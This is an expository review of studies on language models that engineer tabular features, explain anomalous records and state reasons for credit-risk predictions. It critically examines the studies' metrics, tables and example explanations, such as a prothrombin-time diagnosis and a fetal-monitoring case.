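Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, found features that passed a similar test but made predictions worse on new rows. They used 27 datasets, after excluding eight that at least one model appeared to have memorised. They gave each of four models a dataset's description, its columns with summary statistics, and a list of 21 operations. The model had to build one feature at a time by applying one operation to one or two columns, and explain its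 choice. Each model made 20 features for each of ten splits of each dataset, and they repeated this five times with the operations in a different order.

Some of the operations are simple arithmetic, while others group the rows first. In the hospital extract, grouping by ward and averaging stay_days would give both surgery patients a value of 13, the mean of 12 and 14. Ranking stays within each ward would show whether a patient stayed longer or shorter than others on the same ward.

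The researchers compared the models' choices with those of OpenFE, a program that generates all possible combinations and keeps those that improve prediction most, without using the columns' meanings. The last column of the table gives the average relative change in AUROC on new rows, compared with using no new features.

| Source of features | Most frequent operation | Share of features | Datasets improved, of 27 | Average change |
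|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFE | Rank within group | 13.4% | 21 | +0.64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mean within group | 19.0% | 16 | +0.17% |
| Mistral 7B | Mean within group | 21.1% | 14 | +0.16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Multiply | 32.3% | 10 | −0.51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Divide | 26.9% | 6 | −1.16% |

GPT-4o-mini used five operations for 94% of its features, and four of them were addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It almost never averaged within groups. If a model chose operations based on what the columns mean, its choices should differ considerably between 27 unrelated tables. They differed somewhat, and on a table about employees' access rights, for example, the models favoured group averages. But one operation in three was a multiplication, which looks more like habit than knowledge of the subject.

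In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the names of the operations with numbers. The models then chose among the operations much more evenly and no longer preferred simple arithmetic. The words "add" and "multiply" probably bias the models' choices, much as column names do.

Küken and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple operations harms prediction. The two models that favoured arithmetic did perform worse, but four models are too few to establish a cause. The researchers also found no operation or type of operation that stood out in the datasets with the largest gains and losses. Lucky results on the validation rows would explain the losses at least as well.

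These were inexpensive models from 2024. GPT-4o was tested on only four of the datasets. It spread its choices more evenly on two of them but still relied heavily on simple operations. A later system, *LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025), produced complex features about 45% of the time. Abhyankar and colleagues attribute this to how their system searches for features. But one of its two prompts tells the model to avoid basic arithmetic and use a list of advanced operations, which may explain much of the difference.

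### Three claims in every rule

FeatLLM, presented in *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning* (2024), makes the language model's assumptions easier to examine. It is designed for tables with only a few labelled rows. The language model infers how each column relates to the answer, then writes rules for each class, such as "glucose is at least 100" for patients with diabetes. Each rule becomes a column that records whether a row satisfies it, and a simple program combines these columns into a prediction.

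The glucose rule combines three claims: that glucose matters for diabetes, that high values go with the disease, and that the boundary lies near 100. Lim and Yoon (2025), in *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, tested these three kinds of claim separately on eight datasets, taking the correct answers from each table's statistics.

**Key columns.** Lim and Yoon identified the columns most strongly associated with the answer, then asked the model to rank all columns by importance. Each key column receives

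rank score = 1 − (rank − 1) / number of columns

and the scores are averaged. In a table with ten columns, a model that puts the two key columns first and fourth scores 1 and 0.7, or 0.85 on average.

The best possible score depends on the table. Diabetes has eight columns, four of them key, so even a perfect ranking scores only 0.81. Blood, a table of blood donors, has four columns, three of them key, so every ranking scores between 0.5 and 0.75. Differences in score between datasets therefore partly reflect how many columns each has and how many of those are key.

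**Direction.** The model predicts whether each key column rises or falls with the answer, and scores 1 if the prediction matches the data and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt asks for a "causal relationship or tendency" based on general knowledge and common sense, but the score depends only on the correlation in the table. In the hospital that moves its oldest patients to a nursing home, a model that predicted longer stays for older patients would score 0, although it would be right about most hospitals.

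**Threshold.** The model names the value that separates the classes, and Lim and Yoon compare it with the value that separates them best in the data. They first rescale both values so that the column's minimum becomes 0 and its maximum becomes 1:

threshold score = 1 − |rescaled model value − rescaled data value|

Suppose a glucose column runs from 0 to 199, the model's value is 100, and the value in the data is 127. The rescaled values are 100/199, or 0.503, and 127/199, or 0.638. They differ by 27/199, or 0.136, so the score is 0.864.

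That result is weaker than it sounds because the measure is lenient. A model that always named the middle of the range could never score below 0.5, and here it would score 0.862, almost the same as a model that used knowledge of diabetes. The score also depends on the column's lowest and highest values. A living patient can't have a glucose level of 0, so the zeros presumably stand for missing measurements. If the lowest real value were 50, the same answer would score 1 − 27/149, or 0.819.

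### What the models got right

Lim and Yoon tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already old in 2025, and five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how the best current models would do. Without example rows, none of the six did consistently well. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best at finding key columns, particularly on Credit-g, the table of loan applicants, but did much worse on direction. Gemma 2 9B was strong on direction and thresholds on Credit-g. Llama 3.1 8B did best on direction, especially on Cultivar, a table of soybean varieties that is unlikely to have been in the models' pretraining data.

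Qwen2.5-7B did well on all three tests for Blood and Diabetes, but its scores on Bank and Adult varied widely from test to test. DeepSeek-7B was the weakest and often answered "neutral" when asked for a direction. Mistral 7B gave made-up answers on Cultivar and on Myocardial, a 111-column table of heart attack patients.

Labelled example rows helped GPT-3.5-Turbo in only about half of the cases, even though they show the model how the columns behave and so could correct such errors.

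| Dataset | Key columns | Direction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No change | No change | Better |
| Bank | Better | Better | No change |
| Blood | Better | Worse | No better, sometimes worse |
| Credit-g | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Cultivar | Better | No change | Better |
| Diabetes | No change | Better | Better |
| Heart | Better | Better | No better, sometimes worse |
| Myocardial | No change | Worse | No better, sometimes worse |

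Which rows the model was given usually mattered more than how many. On Credit-g, well-chosen rows greatly improved its answers on direction. But Lim and Yoon chose good and bad rows by their position relative to the correct threshold, which a user with a new table wouldn't know. Adding descriptions to bare column names didn't always help either, and it made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse at finding the key columns of Blood and Cultivar.

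### A rule that gets diabetes backwards

Lim and Yoon give an example of a badly wrong rule of the kind FeatLLM can produce, in which glucose of at most 100 and insulin of at most 10 together indicate diabetes. People with untreated diabetes have high blood glucose, and the glucose column in this table records the level two hours into a glucose tolerance test, when a value under 100 is healthy.

The insulin condition sounds more reasonable, because in one form of diabetes the body produces very little insulin. But low insulin raises glucose, so this condition does not fit the rule's glucose condition. In the widely used public copy of this table, nearly half of the insulin values are also 0, almost certainly because nobody measured them, so the condition "at most 10" would mostly select patients without a measurement.

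The direction test would catch the error about glucose, but a test of usefulness might miss it, because a predictive program could learn that patients who satisfy the rule rarely have diabetes and treat satisfying it as a sign of health. Lim and Yoon don't report how often models write such rules.

The researchers tried using their three tests as a filter. FeatLLM combines ten sets of rules, and they either kept the three sets with the best scores or dropped the three with the worst. With four labelled rows of Credit-g, keeping the best three raised the AUROC from 0.523 to 0.578. This was the largest relative gain, but it is uncertain because the results came from three runs, with standard deviations of 0.084 without the filter and 0.054 with it. On Adult and Diabetes, where FeatLLM already did well, the better of the two filters changed the AUROC by at most about 0.01.

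The filter also needs the correct columns, directions and thresholds, which its users wouldn't know. Four labelled rows are far too few to work these out, so an expert would have to supply them. An expert who knows them could probably write the rules without a language model.

### How much of the gain comes from meaning

When Hollmann and colleagues hid the column names and dataset description from GPT-4, CAAFE's mean AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.800, barely above the 0.798 without new features. With GPT-3.5, hiding them made almost no difference (0.807 against 0.806). Most of the GPT-4 drop may come from one dataset, tic-tac-toe, where losing the gain from new features would alone lower the mean by 0.018.

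LLM-FE searches more widely than CAAFE. It stores its best programs for building features, shows several of them to the language model and asks for an improved version. It then scores the new programs on validation rows and repeats these steps. Abhyankar and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5-Turbo, removing one part at a time. Relative to a score of 1 for the complete system, LLM-FE scored 0.626 with neutral column names and no task description. It scored 0.587 when it kept the original names and description but did not repeatedly improve its programs. Removing the example rows made little difference.

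These numbers can't be simple ratios of accuracy. A standard predictive program averaged 0.820 accuracy with no new features and 0.840 with those from LLM-FE, so removing LLM-FE entirely would still leave about 98% of the accuracy. The ablation shows that column meanings and feedback from the scores both matter, and that the feedback matters at least as much as the meanings, but it doesn't show how large either effect is in practice.

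Memorisation may also have contributed to the gains. On five datasets that GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have seen, LLM-FE raised accuracy by at most half a percentage point. LLM-FE did no better with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with the older Qwen2.5-72B on any of nine classification datasets, though most of the differences were small.

### Adding curated knowledge to the names

If a model's own knowledge is unreliable, one remedy is to supply better knowledge. *KnowFeat* (You, Li and colleagues, September 2026) gave a language model lists of risk indicators, detection rules and expert opinions along with the column names. Its system also tests new columns more strictly than CAAFE does. A column has to separate the classes better than 95% of 100 random columns, must not duplicate existing features, and normally has to raise the AUROC of a predictive program. The researchers set aside a fifth of each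 dataset only for the final measurement.

For the heart data, a table of 918 patients, the researchers added the curated knowledge step by step: 12 indicators, 10 rules and 8 expert opinions.

| What the system used | AUROC on the heart data |
|---|---|
| Original columns, no new features | 0.928 |
| Column names and basic statistics | 0.922 |
| The same plus indicators | 0.920 |
| The same plus indicators and rules | 0.925 |
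| The same plus indicators, rules and opinions | 0.920 |
| Complete system in the main comparison | 0.928 |

You et al. point out that column names and basic statistics achieved an AUROC of 0.922, which is 99.4% of the complete system's 0.928. The curated knowledge added at most 0.006. But the original columns also had an AUROC of 0.928, so the complete system did no better than building no features. The last two rows seem to describe the same set of knowledge, yet they differ by 0.008, more than the supposed benefit of that knowledge. The final test had so few patients that the 95% confidence interval for the complete system runs from 0.888 to 0.964.

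The Heart dataset is hard to improve on because its original columns already predict well. Across 12 public datasets, KnowFeat had the best average rank of seven methods, but its median AUROC gain over the original columns was only 0.0025. The one large gain, from 0.737 to 0.853, was on a table of telephone customers who might cancel their contracts. The researchers supplied no curated knowledge for this table, only column names, data types and basic statistics, so the language model's own knowledge and the strict tests were evidently enough.

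Three runs of the complete system on the heart data produced 37, 36 and 45 features. Any two runs shared only about two or three feature names, yet the AUROC stayed between 0.923 and 0.927. On Credit-g, no two runs shared any names. You and colleagues take this as evidence that the tests keep performance stable whatever the model proposes. It also means that very different explanations can accompany equally good predictions, so a good score gives little reason to prefer one set of explanations to another. However, the comparison used only names, and two features with different names may contain the same formula.

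### Newer models and better records

KnowFeat used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from 2026. Replacing it with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the AUROC by 0.002 on the heart data and lowered it by 0.017 on Credit-g. You et al. also ran the older methods with GPT-5.6-Luna on their newest datasets. CAAFE raised the AUROC by 0.018 for the telephone customers and by 0.005 for a table of software defects, and lowered it by 0.001 for credit defaults. FeatLLM's AUROC stayed within 0.006 of that of the original columns on all four datasets. Newer models have not brought large gains in prediction, though none of these is among the strongest of late 2026. These comparisons also did not measure whether newer models give fewer false reasons, which is quite possible even if prediction hardly improves.

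KnowFeat does keep better records of the reasons for its features. Each feature has a card that lists the knowledge and reasoning behind it, the code and the test results. One card, from a simulated set of digital payments, cites an expert opinion that trading at night in border regions is a typical sign of cross-border money laundering. The feature multiplies an indicator for two border regions by the share of transactions outside working hours. Adding the feature slightly raised the share of suspicious transactions that the system found, and the system accepted it.

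The card lets readers check the feature against its source, and the two don't quite match. The expert mentioned night-time, but the code counts every transaction between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., which is 14 hours of the day. None of the system's tests compares the code with the opinion it cites. Because the payments are simulated, the improvement shows only that the simulation contains such a pattern, not that real money launderers behave this way.

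Staff at a Chinese bank who reviewed the cards said that checking a feature took 15 to 30 minutes instead of two to three hours. The study does not report whether they found more of the errors.

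## Can a model's explanation of an anomaly be trusted?

When a model explains why a record looks abnormal, the user usually has nothing to test the explanation against, whereas a user who asks for a new feature can at least test whether it improves prediction.

The fifth patient in the invented hospital extract had a PT of 31.0. A model might write that this value is unusually high, that it lies outside the healthy range for a clotting time, and that the patient is taking warfarin. The first claim is about rarity, and anyone can check it by sorting the column. The second is that the value breaks a rule of the domain, and to check it a reader has to know that PT is a clotting time in seconds and find a reference range outside the table. The third claim names a cause, which only the patient's medication list could confirm.

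Each of these claims can be true without the others. A patient aged 104 is rare but breaks no rule. In the diabetes table described earlier, an insulin value of 0 is very common but almost certainly not a real measurement. An explanation can therefore be right that a value is rare even if the cause it gives is made up. The reader is likely to check the claim about rarity because it is easy to check, find that it is true, and trust the rest.

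### Scores without reasons

Some detectors measure only rarity. In *AnoLLM*, Tsai, Teng and colleagues (2025) further trained a small language model on normal rows written as text, such as "transaction location is San Jose, CA". The model assigns a probability to each part of a new row, and the anomaly score is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. If the model gives San Jose a probability of 0.4 for a customer and Delhi 0.001, San Jose adds 0.9 to the score and Delhi adds 6.9. The score depends on column order, so the system averages it over 21 random orders.

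This method performed best on six datasets that mix text, categories and numbers, and about as well as the best standard methods on 30 mostly numerical ones. It remained effective without column names. But the score shows only how unlikely a row is according to the model, so a purchase made with a stolen card and one made by the cardholder on holiday in India could get the same score.

In *LLM as Detector*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (August 2026) present LLM-Detector, a system in which a language model writes Python code that scores any new row from 0 to 100. They give the model a summary of the normal rows, with the average and spread of each column, a graph of which columns depend on which, and some typical rows. One part of the score measures how far each value is from its column's average. Another adds points when a value is abnormal although the columns it depends on are normal,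 and the last measures how unusual the combination of values is. The researchers report consistent improvements over 15 other methods on 24 datasets.

A user can rerun this program and see which part raised the score. Nguyen and colleagues call the second part a "causal violation", but it doesn't identify a cause. Suppose the hospital's table had a column for warfarin and the graph linked it to PT. A PT of 31.0 in a patient not taking warfarin would count as a violation. This would rule out warfarin as the cause, but it wouldn't rule out any other possible cause.

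### Finding values that break a rule

*TABARD* (Roy Choudhury, Kaniyar Narayana Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find errors in tables. GPT-4o inserted eight kinds of error into a collection of 5,295 tables, leaving some clean. Two people reviewed 15% of the altered tables and agreed closely with GPT-4o about which cells were anomalous.

The next table shows GPT-4o's results, in percent, on one set of short tables. With repeated checks, the model reasons through the table several times, verifies its answers and takes a majority vote. With written rules, it is given the column names and up to 20 different values from each column, and writes rules that a program then applies to every row. "Found" is the share of altered cells that the method flagged, and "correct" is the share of flagged cells that had been altered.

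| Kind of error | Example | Repeated checks: found | Repeated checks: correct | Written rules: found | Written rules: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | A negative quantity | 79.3 | 51.9 | 95.0 | 32.8 |
| Normalisation | A breach of database design rules | 66.7 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 15.4 |
| Logical | An order placed after it was shipped | 52.8 | 36.5 | 67.1 | 16.7 |
| Temporal | An online order from the year 1600 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 33.0 | 9.4 |
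| Security | An unencrypted card number | 43.2 | 46.2 | 68.2 | 19.1 |
| Calculation | A wrong total | 41.6 | 41.4 | 57.9 | 10.3 |
| Factual | "Atlantis" as a customer's location | 37.9 | 40.9 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| Consistency | The same order number twice | 29.2 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 23.4 |

Written rules found more errors of every kind except temporal ones, but on average only 18% of the cells they flagged were counted as errors. Roy Choudhury and colleagues mainly blame rules that were too strict. A model that has seen 20 values may write a rule that rejects valid but uncommon values. Some of the false alarms may also have been real mistakes in the original tables, because only inserted errors were counted.

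Models newer than GPT-4o still have this problem. *SEC-FinTables* (2026), a test with 103,395 real and altered financial tables, found that models had "only partial competence" at detecting logical inconsistencies.

An anomaly isn't always an error. Roy Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a date written day first in a column where the other dates start with the month. The date may still be right. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) points out that finding a wrong value doesn't tell you the right one. If the PT of 31.0 is a typing error, the clerk may have meant 13.0, 11.0 or 21.0.

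### What descriptions add to detection

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models for both anomaly scores and reasons in *ReTabAD*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They collected 20 public datasets and restored information that earlier benchmarks had removed, including the original units, categories written as words and a description of every column.

The full prompt gives the model the role of an expert on the dataset. It supplies background on the dataset, the definition of an anomaly, the column descriptions and a "Normal Range" for each numerical column. This range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the column's values in the normal rows set aside for training. Guidelines on what to look for come next, followed by up to 15 records at a time. For each record, the model returns an anomaly score from 0 to 1, a list of key features and a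 written reason. It gets no training and no solved examples.

The researchers compared four versions of the prompt. The table gives the average AUROC over the 20 datasets for five models, all of which now have successors.

| Information in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-235B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ranges, anonymised columns | 0.691 | 0.725 | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
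| Normal ranges, column descriptions | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.703 |
| Column descriptions, background | 0.673 | 0.741 | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.705 |
| All of these | 0.847 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.735 | 0.726 |

Every model had a higher AUROC with the full prompt than with anonymised columns. Yoon and colleagues report an average gain of 7.6 percentage points, but their own figures give 7.3, or 5.2 without Gemini. Gemini scored 0.847, above the 0.825 of the best conventional detector, which was trained on normal rows from each dataset. When the prompt included descriptions and background but not the normal ranges, three of the five models did worse than with anonymised columns.

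Most of Gemini's gain, from 0.721 to 0.847, came with the background, which includes the definition of an anomaly. In many of these datasets, the anomalies are ordinary records, such as people who earn more than $50,000, bank customers who accepted an offer, or wines from one of three grape varieties. In a dataset of spinal measurements, the anomalies are the healthy spines, because the benchmark treats the diseased ones as normal. A model can't work this out just by spotting odd values. On that dataset, Gemini scored 0.461 and 0.403 without the background, which is worse than guessing, and 0.755 with the full prompt.

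The gain therefore comes partly from telling the model what to look for. Memory may also have contributed, because the background names the dataset and several of these tables are famous. The full prompt also has more detailed guidelines, so Gemini's 15.6-point gain doesn't measure the value of column descriptions alone.

### Do models name the right columns?

To evaluate the explanations, Yoon and colleagues compared the key features that Gemini named with those that mattered to a standard predictive program. They trained the program on the correct labels, calculated SHAP values for each anomalous row, and listed the K features with the largest values. The agreement between the two lists is

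F1@K = 2 × number of features on both lists / total length of the two lists

Suppose PT, age and ward have the largest SHAP values for a patient, and the model names PT, age and stay_days. Two features appear on both lists, so F1@3 is 4/6, or 0.67.

The paper's main text reports results for three datasets, all with large gains. The appendix covers all 20, and they are listed here from the largest gain in F1@1 to the largest loss. "Without" means normal ranges and anonymised columns, and "with" means the full prompt.

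| Dataset | Rows counted as anomalies | F1@1 without | F1@1 with | F1@3 without | F1@3 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | The more aggressive brain tumours | 0.009 | 0.551 | 0.044 | 0.589 |
| Wine | One grape variety | 0.367 | 0.773 | 0.367 | 0.773 |
| Glass | Less common kinds of glass | 0.000 | 0.361 | 0.000 | 0.361 |
| Equip | Faulty equipment | 0.367 | 0.621 | 0.358 | 0.619 |
| Campaign | Customers who accepted an offer | 0.129 | 0.344 | 0.224 | 0.466 |
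| Gallstone | Patients with gallstones | 0.071 | 0.228 | 0.050 | 0.174 |
| Churn | Customers who left | 0.133 | 0.288 | 0.160 | 0.400 |
| Cirrhosis | Patients who died | 0.127 | 0.281 | 0.155 | 0.212 |
| Wbc | Malignant breast tumours | 0.110 | 0.259 | 0.170 | 0.340 |
| Vertebral | Healthy spines | 0.233 | 0.350 | 0.425 | 0.422 |
| Seismic | Hazardous states in mines | 0.236 | 0.301 | 0.224 | 0.332 |
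| Credit | Customers who defaulted | 0.111 | 0.140 | 0.253 | 0.349 |
| Yeast | Proteins in a rare location | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
| Census | People with high incomes | 0.177 | 0.196 | 0.165 | 0.257 |
| Automobile | Cars with a high insurance risk | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.042 |
| Cardiotocography | Suspect or pathological fetal states | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.210 | 0.199 |
| Stroke | Patients who had a stroke | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.493 | 0.482 |
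| Backdoor | Network attacks | 0.452 | 0.356 | 0.397 | 0.413 |
| Covertype | One type of forest | 0.488 | 0.322 | 0.542 | 0.350 |
| Quasar | Quasars | 0.762 | 0.497 | 0.825 | 0.514 |

F1@1 rose on 14 datasets, fell on five and stayed at 0 on one. The mean rose from 0.25 to 0.35, so agreement on the most important feature remained low even with the full prompt. Some figures need checking, because the starting value for Campaign is 0.129 in the appendix but 0.086 in the main text, and Wine has identical values for F1@1 and F1@3.

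The gain on Glioma is huge because the model had almost nothing to single out when the columns were anonymised. Nearly all of them record whether a gene has a mutation, and both yes and no occur in normal rows. Once the model saw the gene names, it could use what it knew about brain tumours.

This measure checks only which columns the model names. "PT is dangerously high" and "PT is dangerously low" would get the same score, whatever cause the model added. The reference list shows which columns helped a program separate the labelled groups, not why a particular patient died. The measure also doesn't show whether the named columns drove the language model's own score, a question that arises for ordinary predictions too.

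Yoon and colleagues also put the model's reasons for high-scoring records back into the prompt as examples. On the cirrhosis data, this improved detection, and reasons from the full prompt helped more than reasons from the prompt with anonymised columns. But as with generated features, a reason can improve results without being true.

### A clotting time of 11.50 seconds

The paper's main example of a good explanation concerns a patient in the cirrhosis data, which comes from a Mayo Clinic study of a chronic liver disease. With anonymised columns, the model's reason was "Feature AP is above the normal range." With the full prompt, it wrote that an "elevated" prothrombin time of 11.50 indicated "compromised liver synthetic function", meaning that the liver was making too little of proteins such as clotting factors. It added that impaired clotting is a direct measure of liver failure and predicts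 death. The patient had died, which the dataset counts as an anomaly. Yoon and colleagues praise the explanation because the model itself supplied the idea of liver synthetic function.

The short reason, which is about rarity, is probably right. The long one describes the patient's other markers as stable, so AP is presumably the prothrombin column. The paper doesn't give the range for that column, but if AP is prothrombin, 11.50 seconds was above the 95th percentile for the patients who counted as normal.

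Calling 11.50 seconds "elevated" is a medical claim that the usual reference range doesn't support. UF Health gives a normal range of 11 to 13.5 seconds, which puts 11.50 near the lower end. The laboratory that tested these patients may have used a lower cutoff for elevated values, but the paper doesn't give one.

The diagnosis has even less support. A long clotting time can be a sign of a failing liver, and it's reasonable to say that impaired clotting predicts death in liver disease. But this applies to the patient only if their clotting was impaired, which the model hasn't shown. The patient's death isn't evidence of impaired clotting either, because the label records only that the patient died, not why.

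The prompt probably encouraged the mistake. To a doctor, a "normal range" usually describes healthy people, but everyone in this table had liver disease, and the range described those who hadn't died during the study. The guidelines also told the model that values outside the range were likely to be abnormal, even though the range was designed to exclude a tenth of the normal training values in each column. In a table with ten unrelated numerical columns, about 65% of normal rows (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would contain at least one value outside its range, which a model could call abnormal and explain.

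### An artifact or a severe event

Another example in the paper comes from fetal monitoring, which records a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions before birth. The model gave one record a score of 0.8 and described a "highly pathological pattern". Its evidence included three prolonged drops in heart rate, a minimum rate of 54 beats per minute, and a fetal movement reading of 304, which it called a "likely artifact or severe event".

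That phrase expresses the uncertainty accurately, but a doctor should ignore an artifact, which is a false reading caused by the equipment, and act quickly on a severe event. The model then counted the 304 among the readings that together pointed to severe fetal distress. An artifact can't be evidence of distress, so by the end of the sentence the explanation no longer allowed for that possibility. Even without the 304, the slow heart rate and the prolonged drops could justify concern.

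A third possibility is that the 304 in the movement column is a correct count and the column's description gives the wrong unit. The accelerations column seems to have this problem. The dataset's description defines accelerations of the heart rate as a number per second, with a normal range of 0 to 0.012, but the record printed in the paper has a value of 3, which looks like a count for the whole recording.

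The printed record has 0 movements and 3 accelerations, but the explanation mentions 304 movements and no accelerations. Yoon and colleagues most likely combined an output with an unrelated record to illustrate the format, so readers can't check the explanation against that record. If the two did belong together, the record would contradict the explanation.

### Causes that are not in the data

The most direct evidence on whether models invent causes comes from phone and wearable data. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to explain 829 days on which a college student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low. One version of the prompt asked what may have caused the anomaly. A stricter version told the models to keep to the evidence, separate observation from inference and admit gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each of the 14,922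 explanations for 16 forms of overreach, such as naming an unsupported cause or inferring a state of mind.

The models usually described the day correctly but then attributed the anomaly to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough evidence. Mistakes about the order of events were very rare. With the open prompt, the average explanation contained slightly more than two of the 16 forms of overreach, most often an unsupported cause. The stricter prompt reduced the overall overreach score by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset. It helped GPT-5-nano much more than Qwen-2.5-7B.

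Additional data didn't reliably help. In one of the three datasets, adding phone use, classes and deadlines only changed the score from 0.170 to 0.168. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details help a model construct a plausible story but don't show that the story is true. If a student sleeps badly the night before a deadline, stress is a plausible explanation, but noisy neighbours may have kept the student awake.

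The question may partly explain the overreach. A day counted as anomalous if it was at least one standard deviation below the student's recent average. On a bell curve, about 16% of days are that low, or roughly one a week, and many of them need no special cause. A model asked for possible causes can lose points for answering "perhaps stress", even though that is what the user wanted. The human check was also limited. Two of the researchers rated 100 explanations and agreed in 75% of cases on whether there was any overreach.

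A model's explanation can be checked in a simulation because the researcher sets the cause. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) used 260 simulated incidents in which a tank's level or a vessel's temperature departed from its expected value. The cause was a real change in the process, a faulty instrument, or corruption of the data on the way to the operator. Conventional detectors identified the cause in 90% of incidents. Four language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, given the same evidence, were right in 47% to 59%, and the largest did no better than the smallest. When the models were given only the raw readings, two of them attributed almost every incident to a faulty instrument.

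The models did better when they only had to put the detectors' verdict into words. Klymenko rated 50 of these explanations and judged 46 faithful to the verdict and its evidence, and five contained an unsupported claim. But a faithful explanation can still be wrong if the verdict is wrong. The detectors were wrong in 26 of the incidents, and in those cases every explanation that passed the system's automatic checks repeated the mistake.

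Somewhat newer models also miss many causes. *SmartBench* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge models' explanations of smart-home anomalies against human-annotated causes. Gemini 3 gave a valid explanation for 74% of the anomalies that could be recognised without context, and Gemini 2.5 for 72%. Most models scored below 70%, and results were noticeably worse for anomalies that depended on context.

A model's plausible stories can still be useful if nobody mistakes them for findings. Real anomalies are often too rare to test a detector on. *AutoAnoEval* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to invent conditions that would be abnormal in a given table, guided by a decision tree that shows how the columns interact. It uses the resulting artificial anomalies to choose between detectors, and on 20 benchmarks the rankings were close to those based on real anomalies. An invented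 anomaly only has to be realistic for this purpose.

### Few experts have rated the explanations

Independent specialists have rarely rated explanations of abnormal records. *ReTabAD* covers seven medical datasets but includes no ratings by doctors, who might well have questioned the prothrombin example. Klymenko was the only person to rate the explanations of the simulated incidents, and Zhu and colleagues checked their sample themselves.

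The closest expert ratings come from computer security. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts rated the usefulness of models' explanations of intrusion-detection rules at an average of 3.0 to 3.1 out of 5. The experts did not rate whether the explanations were true, and none of the explanations were about individual records.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared models' explanations with descriptions of real attack activity. The average scores for four tasks ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5. However, another language model assigned the scores, and two of the researchers checked only 30 explanations by hand. The scores also cover only activity that the models had correctly identified as part of an attack. They exclude explanations of harmless activity that the models had flagged by mistake, where any explanation of an attack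 would have been invented.

Even an expert's score could hide an unsupported claim if it covered the whole explanation. If a doctor gave the prothrombin explanation 3 out of 5, the score would average a probably correct claim about rarity in the table, a doubtful claim that the value is "elevated", and an unsupported diagnosis. Scoring the rarity, the medical rule and the cause separately would show which part had failed.

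## Do the reasons a model gives match what drives its predictions?

A model's stated reason can be true of the data without having influenced its prediction. Suppose a language model gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying a loan and cites her high debt-to-income ratio as a factor against her. The reason is true of the data if borrowers with higher ratios repay less often. To test whether the ratio influenced the prediction, someone has to submit the same application with a lower ratio. If the estimate is still 60%, the ratio made no difference, and something else, perhaps her postcode, kept the estimate down.

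A reason can also match what drives the prediction but be wrong about the data. Suppose the model writes that the loan is for a wedding, which makes repayment less likely, and its estimate of the chance of repayment rises to 70% when the purpose is changed to "car". The change shows that the purpose did affect the prediction. But if the lender's records show that people repay wedding loans as often as any others, the model's reason is wrong about wedding loans.

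### Stated effects and measured effects

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared what models said about loan applications with what influenced their estimates. The loans came from LendingClub, an American company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. Three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) read 21 features of each loan and estimated the probability of full repayment, with no solved examples in the prompt. In a separate prompt, the researchers gave each model only the name of a feature and asked whether it would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

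They then calculated SHAP values for 250 loans. For a language model, this means asking about the same loan many times, each time replacing some of its features with those of typical loans, and recording how the estimate changes. This took about 440 queries per loan, or 110,000 for each model. These values describe the language model's own estimates, whereas the SHAP values Yoon and colleagues used to check explanations of anomalies came from a separate program.

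The paper compares the models' stated effects with SHAP values for two features, the debt-to-income ratio and the sub-grade, which is the lender's credit rating from A1 to G5. All three models described the ratio's effect as negative. Llama's and Qwen's estimates fell as the ratio rose, but Gemma's SHAP values turned positive at high ratios, so very high ratios raised its estimate. For the sub-grade, the stated effects matched the SHAP values in all three models. One disagreement in six comparisons is too few to support the paper's summary that the explanations "often fail to align" with the SHAP values.

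The paper also reports that a higher interest rate lowered the estimates of all three language models but raised those of LightGBM, a standard program trained on the loans. Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so high rates almost certainly go with missed payments, and the difference doesn't show that the language models were wrong about borrowers. Once a program has taken the sub-grade into account, the rate can have a small remaining effect in an unexpected direction.

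In a follow-up with more features, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on three financial datasets with 12 to 20 numeric features each. They called a feature's measured effect positive if the correlation between its values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. The table shows how often the models' statements agreed with the measured effects, averaged over the datasets. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time.

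| Model | Direction only | Direction and a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Asking for a reason raised every average, though agreement fell in four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen did worse than guessing whether or not it was asked for a reason.

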